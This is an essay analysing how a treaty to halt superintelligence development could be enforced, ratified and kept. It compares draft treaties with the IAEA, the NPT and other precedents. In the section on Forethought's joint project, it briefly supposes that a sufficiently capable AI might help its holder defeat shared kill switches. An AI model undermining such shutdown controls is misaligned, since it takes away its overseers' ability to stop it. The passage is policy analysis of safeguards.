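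A superintelligence treaty would be easier to start in one respect, because nobody yet has a superintelligence to destroy. Governments would still argue about whether halting training or verification should come first. China would probably want training to halt first, since American developers could otherwise extend their lead while inspectors counted chips. The United States would want proof that Chinese laboratories had stopped before it halted its own training. The US–China council draft mostly follows Gromyko's order, because its training limits have no grace period, while parties get 120 days to move their chips into declared sites. Scher and colleagues also outline a staged version that starts with transparency measures, which Baruch might have preferred.

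### How the IAEA refers violations to the Security Council

The founders of the IAEA later separated finding violations from imposing the heaviest penalties. The agency's board, where no country has a veto, decides whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement. The board can cut off the agency's help and call for the return of materials already supplied. On the board's recommendation, the general conference can suspend a state's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. For sanctions or force, the board has to report the state to the Security Council, where any permanent member can protect an ally by blocking action, though the board's public finding still stands.

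Iran's case shows how long this can take.

| Date | What happened | Full months since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August 2002 | An exiled opposition group reveals secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak | 0 |
| 24 September 2005 | The IAEA board finds Iran in non-compliance, 22–1 with 12 abstentions | 37 |
| 4 February 2006 | The board votes 27–3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council | 41 |
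| 31 July 2006 | The Security Council makes the demand to suspend enrichment legally binding | 47 |
| 23 December 2006 | The Security Council imposes its first sanctions | 52 |

Much of the delay came from investigation and diplomacy. By September 2005, after two and a half years of work, inspectors still could not clarify important issues, according to Langenbach. Iran had suspended enrichment in October 2003 while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany. The board twice put off reporting Iran, even after finding it in non-compliance, to give it another chance to choose diplomacy, as the American delegation explained in Iran Watch's *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006).

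Some of that patience won votes for reporting Iran to the UN Security Council. Kerr's *IAEA Cites Iran on Safeguards Failures* reports that Russia and China abstained in the September 2005 vote. They voted to report Iran in February 2006, after the United States and the Europeans had spent months supporting Russian diplomacy, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*. Either country could have vetoed the sanctions that followed, so a quicker referral might have achieved less.

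The sanctions did not end the dispute. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites without the Security Council's authorisation. Gulf News' *Timeline traces rise of crisis, collapse of deal, war and fragile ceasefire* covers the dispute into 2026.

An AI treaty could not wait the 52 months that Iran's case took to reach its first sanctions. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit in their draft, in about four months. It could do that 13 times in 52 months.

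### From a complaint to a ruling

Article XI of the US–China council draft is much faster, at least at the beginning. Any party can complain about another by notifying it and sending copies to the director-general and the executive council. The accused must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation, and the drafters think even five days may be too long.

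An accuser that is not satisfied with the explanation can take the matter to the council. The council can order more documents, hold closed technical sessions or approve a challenge inspection, which must begin within 24 hours, so inspectors could be inside a suspect data centre on the sixth day. If the council then finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend the "protective actions" in Article XII.

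The draft sets deadlines only for the accused, not for the council's ruling, the stage that took up the last 15 months of the case against Iran. The council also acts by consensus, so the United States and China, the two countries most able to build superintelligence, could each block a ruling against themselves. The ISIA draft from If Anyone Builds It has the same deadlines but would let a majority of its 15-seat council rule against anyone.

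A veto over findings is dangerous because Article XII would let a government that cannot get a ruling act on its intelligence reports and fears alone. Negotiators could reduce the danger by separating findings from punishment, as the IAEA does. A majority of the council or a panel of experts would decide what happened, and the veto would cover only the punishment. An accused great power would still escape the council's sanctions, but other governments would know whether the accusation was true.

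### Protective actions

Under Article XII, any party with "credible evidence" that someone is building superintelligence, or is about to start, may use force to stop it. This can include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The party does not need the council's permission, but except in emergencies it must first try other means, such as sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.

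The article applies to states that never joined the treaty and to states that have left it. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that a breakout to superintelligence by anyone "cannot be allowed to happen even once". The Non-Proliferation Treaty survived after four countries acquired the bomb outside it, but if a single misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, a treaty to prevent one could not survive a single exception. A government that doubts the danger is that great will see little reason to give its neighbours such a right.

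Under the draft, a strike must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must try to spare civilians. The attacker may not seize territory or change the regime. It must publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The council reviews each action afterwards. In return, the other parties promise not to treat a proper protective action as aggression or to retaliate against it.

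The first objection is legal. The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Article 51 recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack. Some lawyers accept force against an attack that is about to happen, but applying this to a model that might become dangerous months later would be a stretch. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and called it self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

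American negotiators faced the same problem in 1946. According to Wu, they suggested that the atomic treaty might define "armed attack" broadly enough to include some preliminary steps. An AI treaty could try a similar definition among its own parties, but the UN Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. The AI treaty also could not remove the rights of a state that had never joined.

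Escalation is the more practical worry. India has nuclear weapons and stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it might stay out of this treaty too. If China bombed an Indian data centre under Article XII, India would have made no promise not to retaliate. The promise is weak even between parties, since it is hard to imagine an American president accepting a Chinese strike on Texas because a treaty allowed it. Mistakes are also likely, since the draft would treat even a weather model as an attempt to build superintelligence if it were large enough.

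A government could also use Article XII as a pretext for an attack. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, citing weapons of mass destruction, and investigators later found no stockpiles. Under the article, the attacker judges its own evidence, and the review comes after the strike. In the US–China draft, either founder could also block a finding that its own strike was unjustified.

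Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can stop a state from defending itself, so it is better to write the conditions down, and that a clear threat should deter more reliably than a vague one. They have a point, since Israel and the United States did not wait for a treaty before they bombed Iran. But the ban on retaliation does more than record what states already do, because it makes attacking less risky. Negotiators could keep the conditions and drop that ban. They could also require an attacker to show the council its evidence before any non-emergency strike.

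### Why a later penalty may not deter

Under most treaties, governments can punish a violator long after the violation, but only if it is still weak enough to punish. A government that expects superintelligence to give it decisive military and economic power would expect to be able to ignore sanctions once it had succeeded. It may sincerely promise today to accept punishment later, but others have no reason to believe it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

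A government has no reason to cheat when

gain from cheating < chance of detection in time × penalty

Suppose cheating is worth 30 to a state and the penalty is 50. Other states have a 90% chance of discovering the violation eventually, but only a 40% chance of discovering it before the project succeeds. Under an ordinary treaty, late discovery still leads to punishment, so the expected penalty is 0.9 × 50 = 45, which is more than cheating is worth. If success puts the cheater beyond punishment, the expected penalty falls to 0.4 × 50 = 20, which is less than cheating is worth, even though the inspectors and the sanctions are the same.

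Decisive power would also be worth far more than 30. If the gain were 300, the penalty would have to exceed 750. That figure is somewhat too high, because a state that others stop in time also loses the gain. Its expected gain is then only 0.6 × 300 = 180, and a penalty above 450 would be enough. If better inspections raised the chance of stopping it in time to 90%, the expected gain would fall to 30 and the original penalty of 50 would again be enough, one-ninth of what would be needed without them.

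The penalties are there for governments that believe they could control a superintelligence. One that shared MIRI's view would need no deterrent.

A violation is detected "in time" if finding the project, judging it and stopping it together take less time than finishing it. If a prohibited run needs four months and intelligence agencies need three to find it, the council and everyone else have one month to judge and stop it. Slowing the cheater down therefore helps as much as speeding up the council. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests aiming to make a prohibited run take more than 100 times as long, which would turn four months into over 30 years.

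Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would be the surest way to do this. Scher and colleagues think a country starting from nothing might then need a decade or more. They decided against it because people would lose the use of existing AI, and because they expect monitoring to work. Keeping the chips and factories leaves everyone else less time to respond, so the lack of a deadline for the council's ruling is a serious gap.

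Another remedy is a penalty that takes effect without a new decision. Scher and colleagues mention chips that would stop working unless several parties kept renewing their licences, though they raise this as a way to discourage withdrawal. A suspect state would have to persuade the others to renew, and they would not need to agree on a punishment. Such chips would also let a rival threaten to switch off a country's hospitals and banks in an unrelated dispute.

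### Guarding against the strongest member

Under Forethought's plan, the Intelsat for AGI, the United States might cooperate until the joint project built AGI and then take over the data centres. The draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, including enforcement, so the United States, with 52%, could block any penalty against itself.

Forethought relies instead on shared kill switches and encrypted model weights as physical checks. Each of the nine founders would hold part of the weights, and unlocking the model would take at least six of them. The treaty text also says the AI should not be loyal to any single country or person, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that.

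Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to split a secret key in this way. To require two holders, they choose a straight line that crosses an axis at the value of the key, then give each holder a different point on the line. Two holders can combine their points to find the line and therefore the key, but one holder learns nothing because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. To require six holders, they use a curve that takes six points to determine, so five founders who pooled their points would still know nothing about the key.

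The mathematics is sound, but it protects the model only while the weights are encrypted. To run the model, the founders have to decrypt it, which leaves usable weights in the chips' memory. American soldiers who entered an American data centre at that point might be able to copy them. The United States could then run the model on computers outside the project, where its allies had no switches. Chips that keep weights encrypted during use would help, but attackers have often broken such protections. The arrangement could also worry Washington, because six allies could decrypt the model without it.

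The kill switches have a different weakness. Forethought does not specify whether one country could use them alone. If it could, the project would be very fragile. Suppose each of the nine founders has a 2% chance a year of triggering a shutdown through an error, a hack or a quarrel. The chance of at least one such shutdown in a year is

1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 17%

If a shutdown needed any three of the nine founders, the chance of a mistaken shutdown would fall to about 0.06%, provided the errors were independent. The United States could then prevent a shutdown only by winning over or disabling six of its eight allies. Requiring three founders therefore looks much better than requiring only one.

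Under any rule, half the switches would control buildings on American soil, where American engineers could disconnect them. The allies would need their own staff at those sites and an agreed list of events that would justify a shutdown, such as troops at the gate or an unexplained copy of the weights. They would also have to act early, since a sufficiently capable AI might help its holder defeat the switches. The Netherlands could stop servicing the machines that make advanced chips, but chips already installed would keep running for years.

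The founders could rehearse a shutdown every few months at every site, including the American ones. If the United States began to postpone the rehearsals, its allies would have to decide how to respond while their shutdown switches still worked.

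## Getting the treaty ratified and keeping members in

Rules on votes, inspections and penalties bind a government only once it has ratified the treaty and the treaty has entered into force. Signing alone does not make a state a party, although under international law a signatory is expected not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify.

In MIRI's summary of the US–China council draft, none of the 15 articles sets conditions for entry into force. The ISIA draft does not set them either. Negotiators would have to add these conditions, and a poor choice could keep the treaty from taking effect for decades.

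### Bargaining abroad and at home

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described treaty-making as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with foreign governments and, at the same time, with the legislators, ministries and companies at home whose support they need. In Putnam's terms, a country's win-set is the range of agreements it would ratify, and a treaty is possible only where the countries' win-sets overlap.

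Suppose the one open question is how many challenge inspections a year each country must accept. The US Senate would ratify any number from 6 to 15, because fewer would miss cheating and more would expose too many secrets. Beijing would accept up to 8, so the treaty could set any number from 6 to 8. If a spying scandal cut Beijing's limit to 5, no treaty could pass, even if both presidents wanted one.

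A narrow win-set can also help a negotiator. If China could accept no more than 6, the United States would have to settle for 6. Each side therefore has a reason to exaggerate how hard ratification would be at home, and if both do, they can miss a deal that both legislatures would have approved.

Putnam distinguished between governments that break their word and governments that cannot get their promises ratified. In July 1997 the US Senate resolved, by 95 votes to 0, that the United States should not sign a climate treaty limiting American emissions unless it also limited those of developing countries. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol the next year anyway, and no president sent it to the Senate.

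### Washington, Beijing and Brussels

A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the US senators voting, or 67 if all 100 vote, so 34 can block it. The Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Its supporters were 19 votes short of 67.

A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but a successor can end it just as easily. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016. Donald Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined and Trump left again. Congress can also approve an agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did in 1972 for a temporary limit on American and Soviet missiles. Senate rules usually let a minority insist on 60 votes, which is still fewer than the 67 needed for a treaty. A 1961 law requires either a treaty or legislation for any agreement that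 obliges the United States to limit its armaments. Lawyers would argue about whether a limit on AI training counts as a limit on armaments.

Senate approval does not guarantee that the United States will stay in a treaty. Presidents have claimed the power to withdraw on their own, as Trump did with the INF Treaty in 2019. Congress tried to prevent this for NATO in 2023 by barring presidents from withdrawing unless two-thirds of the Senate approves or Congress passes a law allowing it. Congress could do the same for an AI treaty, though no court has tested the NATO provision.

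In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress approves major treaties. The committee ratified the agreement that founded WAICO in less than four months. Its vote is hardly ever in doubt, so the bargaining happens earlier, among party leaders, ministries and the military. Outsiders cannot see this bargaining, so an American negotiator would struggle to tell whether a claim that "the army will never accept this" was true. An obedient legislature does not guarantee ratification, however. China signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 and still has not ratified it.

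In the EU, the Commission usually negotiates treaties, the European Parliament gives its consent and the member governments conclude them together. But national security remains the responsibility of each member state, so a treaty covering both companies and military data centres would probably also need ratification by all 27 members. Several national parliaments had still not ratified the EU's 2016 trade agreement with Canada years after it was signed.

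Most of that agreement has nevertheless applied since 2017, because the two sides agreed to apply it provisionally. A superintelligence treaty could also apply provisionally, so that chip declarations start on the day of signature. An American president would still need existing legal powers to require companies to make those declarations.

### How many ratifications, and whose

| Treaty | Condition for entry into force | Result |
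|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 11 states with two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals | In force after 15 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 others | In force after 20 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 states | In force after more than 4 years |
| Law of the Sea Convention | Any 60 states | In force after almost 12 years |
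| Nuclear test ban treaty | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | An agreed annex, then any 60 states | Not yet open for signature |

The drafters of the test ban wanted every country that might build a bomb to join before the treaty took effect. They therefore named the 44 states that had research or power reactors at the time, as Reaching Critical Will explains. By the end of August 2026 the treaty had 179 parties, but nine of the 44 were not among them, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). These include the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel, which have signed without ratifying, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed.

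Russia, the ninth, ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify. A treaty that takes too long to enter into force can therefore lose support.

Every name on such a list gives one more government a veto. If each named state had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 would do so is

0.95⁴⁴ ≈ 10%

With two named states it would be about 90%. States don't actually decide independently, since India's choice influences Pakistan's and the United States' choice influences China's, but the case for a short list still holds.

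The test ban has had some success. Its preparatory organisation has built a worldwide system for detecting explosions, and countries have carried out fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. But no one can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force, and in late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing. A preparatory commission for AI could also start counting chips before ratification, but it could not send inspectors into a suspect data centre without the consent of the owner's government.

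A halt on superintelligence would need the states able to build it, so it makes sense for the treaty to take effect only once the United States, China and perhaps a few dozen other states have ratified it. Drafters could instead adapt the Montreal Protocol's rule and require ratification by states with a set share of the world's computing power, but naming the two countries is safer because new data centres keep changing those shares.

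### The pandemic treaty's missing annex

The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, after more than three years of talks, but left its most contested part unfinished. Habibi and Phelan (2025) explain in *Building the Ship while Sailing* that governments moved the details of pathogen access and benefit-sharing into a separate annex. Countries would share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and receive some of the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs. No government can sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex.

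Governments missed their May 2026 target for finishing the pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement, and the World Health Assembly gave them another year, according to Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*. They are now considering two rival models. The African countries want pathogen materials and data to stay with the countries or regions that supply them, and want manufacturers to get access only after signing a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. The EU's model differs on who holds the material and when a company's duty to share begins. Governments also disagree about whether the annex should contain full contracts or only minimum terms.

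Ramakrishnan (2026) reported in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that some delegations at the September session saw no reason to rush. Cullinan (2026) reported in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* that Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group in November, rejected "access by design and benefit by convenience". The November round ended on the 13th without an annex. Governments reaffirmed that they would finish it for the May 2027 Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

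Poorer countries had good reason to tie the two texts together, since they would have little left to bargain with once the main agreement was in force. But holding the agreement back puts pressure only on governments that want it, and Think Global Health questioned whether the arrangement gives any country leverage. The Group of 77 could likewise refuse to sign an AI treaty until it had an annex on computing power. A two-year delay for that would be too long for a halt. Negotiators would do better to put a modest, definite benefit in the main text, such as access to existing models, and let the conference of the parties add to it.

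The Pandemic Agreement also contains a sovereignty clause, Article 22, which denies the WHO's secretariat any authority to change a country's laws or policies, or to impose travel bans, vaccination mandates or lockdowns ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025).

The clause did not keep the United States in the WHO. Trump ordered withdrawal on 20 January 2025, four months before the Assembly adopted the agreement, and the withdrawal took effect a year after his order. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the American health secretary, told the Assembly that the agreement would "lock in all of the dysfunctions" he saw in the organisation, according to the socialist news site WSWS (2025). The clause's promise about lockdowns did not address his complaint, which was about the WHO itself.

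An AI treaty could not copy Article 22, because an agency with no power to make states act could not stop a training run. The treaty could instead state that the agency has no authority over AI below the treaty's limits.

### Rewriting the seabed rules for a country that stayed out

Governments made larger concessions to the United States over deep-sea mining. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created an International Seabed Authority to license mining beyond national waters, and gave it its own mining company, the Enterprise. Part XI of the convention capped production and could require private miners to sell their technology to the Enterprise. President Ronald Reagan refused to sign, and most other industrial countries did not ratify.

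By late 1993, 60 states had ratified the convention, nearly all of them developing countries. It was about to enter into force without the countries that had the money and equipment to mine the seabed. In July 1994, UN members adopted an agreement that rewrote Part XI. It removed the production caps and the compulsory technology transfer, and ended the duty to fund the Enterprise. It also guaranteed the United States a council seat if it joined, and let groups of states with shared interests, such as the main investors, block council decisions.

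The United States signed the new agreement a day later, and President Bill Clinton sent the package to the Senate that October. The Senate has never held a full vote on it. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, the minimum needed to block it. In April 2025, Trump ordered officials to speed up American licences for mining in international waters, bypassing the Authority.

The concessions did some good, since Germany, Japan and Britain all joined within three years. But developing countries had given up terms they valued, partly to secure an American ratification that never came, and they could not take the concessions back. The American negotiators had probably bargained in good faith, but they did not control the votes needed to ratify.

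The same thing could easily happen with a veto or a weighted vote in a superintelligence agency. Other governments could guard against it by making each concession conditional on ratification. The United States would get its veto on the day it ratified, and the offer would lapse after, say, two years. They could also ask to hear from senators early. From 1985 a bipartisan group of senators observed the arms talks in Geneva, and in 1988 the Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5. Reagan's standing with conservatives surely helped too.

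### What could bring reluctant states in

Scher and colleagues would offer countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and impose sanctions if those incentives failed. Under the harsher ISIA draft, only parties could own or operate AI chips that, if unsupervised, might contribute to superintelligence.

Penalties like this can be powerful. In Barrett's example of 100 identical states, a member that left a large treaty saved 3.5 and lost 1, so it gained 2.5. If outsiders lost trade worth more than 2.5, nobody would want to leave. But the penalty hurts only if the members control something outsiders need. A treaty that included the United States and the main chip suppliers could put great pressure on Brazil or the Gulf states, while one without the United States could put very little on Washington.

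Forethought considers how smaller countries might push the United States into a joint project. The Netherlands could threaten to withhold the machines that print advanced chips, and others could threaten to close their markets to American AI. Such threats are hard to believe at present, partly because these allies would be risking American military protection. Forethought concedes that the threats look far-fetched, but expects governments to act differently if they believe AGI is close.

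Forethought proposes giving non-member countries in good standing 10% of the project's shares, half divided equally by country and half by population. Suppose 180 countries qualified, with 8 billion people in total, and the project paid out $1 trillion a year. India would receive about $9.4 billion, or some $6 a person. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would get $278 million, or nearly $28,000 a person. The formula favors small states, which could win a vote at the UN, and offers little for its size to a large country that might build a frontier model.

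Most countries would also give up nothing to qualify, so the money would do more to win their goodwill than to restrain their AI training. To be in good standing, a country must not train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP without permission. That limit is a thousand times the one in the MIRI drafts and far beyond what nearly all of these countries could afford.

Forethought also proposes promising these countries that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Such promises have a poor record. Russia, the United States and Britain gave Ukraine assurances in 1994 when it agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia invaded it 20 years later. Alliances have been more effective. In the 1970s the United States persuaded South Korea to drop a nuclear weapons programme largely by threatening to withdraw its military protection.

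### The exchange in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accepted inspections and kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to share that technology and to negotiate disarmament. The treaty probably kept some states from acquiring nuclear weapons, but many governments complain that it made the five powers' privileged status permanent.

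The states without nuclear weapons had one strong source of leverage, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty's initial term ran out in 1995. That year they agreed to extend it indefinitely, and the nuclear powers promised, among other things, to complete a test ban by 1996. Diplomats finished the text of the test ban on time, but it is still not in force, and the states without nuclear weapons can no longer threaten to let the Non-Proliferation Treaty lapse. They made the same mistake as the developing countries did over the seabed, which was to make a permanent concession in return for an agreement that others still had to ratify.

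The exchange weakened again in 2008, when the main nuclear suppliers agreed to trade with India even though it had never joined the treaty. India got much of the benefit without accepting the restraint. An AI treaty that reserved chips for its members would face pressure to make a similar exception as soon as a large, friendly country stayed out.

A halt would be fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in one way, since the United States and China would have to stop training too. They would still have the advantage of their council seats and the large models they already own. Giving other countries access to those models over the internet would cost little and would be safer than shipping chips, which a country could use to train new models. But the supplier could cut off access in a quarrel, and governments at the Bridgetown summit wanted to build and test AI on their own terms. Monitored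 regional data centres would give them more independence.

### Paying for the agency

The ISIA draft would charge members on a scale derived from the UN's, with a floor and a ceiling set by the executive council. At current UN rates, an agency costing $1 billion a year would receive about $220 million from the United States, $200 million from China and $10,000 from each of the poorest members. These dues would pay for inspections, so inspections would not depend on donors, who might attach conditions. Voluntary contributions could pay for safety research and capacity-building.

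Two governments would still provide 42% of the budget. According to Pharmaceutical Technology, the United States was the WHO's largest funder when it decided to leave, and the WHO says the country left with two years of dues unpaid. Capping each country's share at 10% would reduce the risk, but the other members would have to pay 80% of the budget instead of 58%, an increase of more than a third. The draft's funding clause sets no penalty for late payment, whereas a UN member that falls two years behind normally loses its vote in the General Assembly.

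The body could also charge a fee on registered chips. At $100 per chip per year, four million chips would bring in $400 million a year, not far below the IAEA's regular budget. Owners would barely notice the fee on a $30,000 chip, but American companies would pay most of it, and Congress would have to agree.

### Leaving the treaty

Both MIRI drafts would last indefinitely, but a party could withdraw with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The test ban treaty requires six months' notice, according to the Peace and Health Blog (2026), and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days.

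During that year, Article XV of *If Anyone Builds It* would require the departing state to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this condition goes further than any they could find in earlier treaties.

North Korea showed how a government can get around a notice period. In March 1993 it gave the required three months' notice that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before the period ended. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and said it needed only one more day. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. An AI treaty should state that a government that suspends its withdrawal must serve the full notice period again if it later decides to leave.

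The surrender of chips would be credible for a small country, but it is hard to imagine the United States shipping three-quarters of the world's large-cluster computing power abroad because a president had decided to leave. The clause could also make ratification harder, since senators would see a treaty the country could never safely quit. Scher and colleagues mention putting key data centres in third countries that could seize them, but senators would probably object to that even more.

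More modest terms could still help. Chips that a country received as a benefit of membership could stay under inspection after it left, as nuclear suppliers often require for reactors and fuel. For the United States and China, the best protection may be early warning, which requires inspectors to keep full access until the notice period ends.

### Starting with incident reports

Scher and colleagues also describe a staged route, as an illustration rather than a recommendation. The United States and China would begin by promising not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would track its own chips. Next they would open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly lists of data centres and high-consequence systems, and warn each other before major training runs. They would then negotiate limits and jointly test inspections before adopting the full treaty.

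Incident reporting is the easiest place to start, because the two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for it. The channel needs no Senate vote, and reports of real failures might persuade a sceptical government that the danger is serious. Governments can also set up incident reporting quickly. After Chernobyl in April 1986, they adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in September, and it entered into force in October, which required the consent of only three states.

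The notes to the ISIA draft advise against smaller steps. If Anyone Builds It argues that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. Scher and colleagues warn that delay would also make a later treaty harder to enforce, because chips would spread and governments might build secret data centres. If three preparatory stages took a year each and algorithms improved tenfold a year, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then achieve what takes 10²⁷ today. Scher and colleagues cite forecasters whose median dates for AI that can automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033, so limits that began in late 2029 could come too late.

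Early steps can also use up the political pressure for later ones. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. This ended most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, and testing continued underground for decades. Governments took another 33 years to adopt a complete ban.

Still, no government is now offering a halt, so there is none for incident reporting to delay. The objection is strongest against a plan in which each stage must succeed before work on the next begins. Governments could instead report incidents while their experts rehearse inspections and their lawyers draft the full treaty. Ratification can then be fast. After years of negotiation, the INF Treaty entered into force less than six months after it was signed.

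Governments could instead ratify all the stages at once, with the later ones taking effect on fixed dates or after an incident of a defined severity. The Senate would then vote only once, but it would have to accept the training limits at the start, when support for them is weakest, so nothing might be ratified. A separate reporting agreement is the safer first step in late 2026, provided it includes a date for the first exchange of data-centre lists. If leaders keep praising the reporting channel but postpone that exchange from one summit to the next, reporting has become a substitute for limits.
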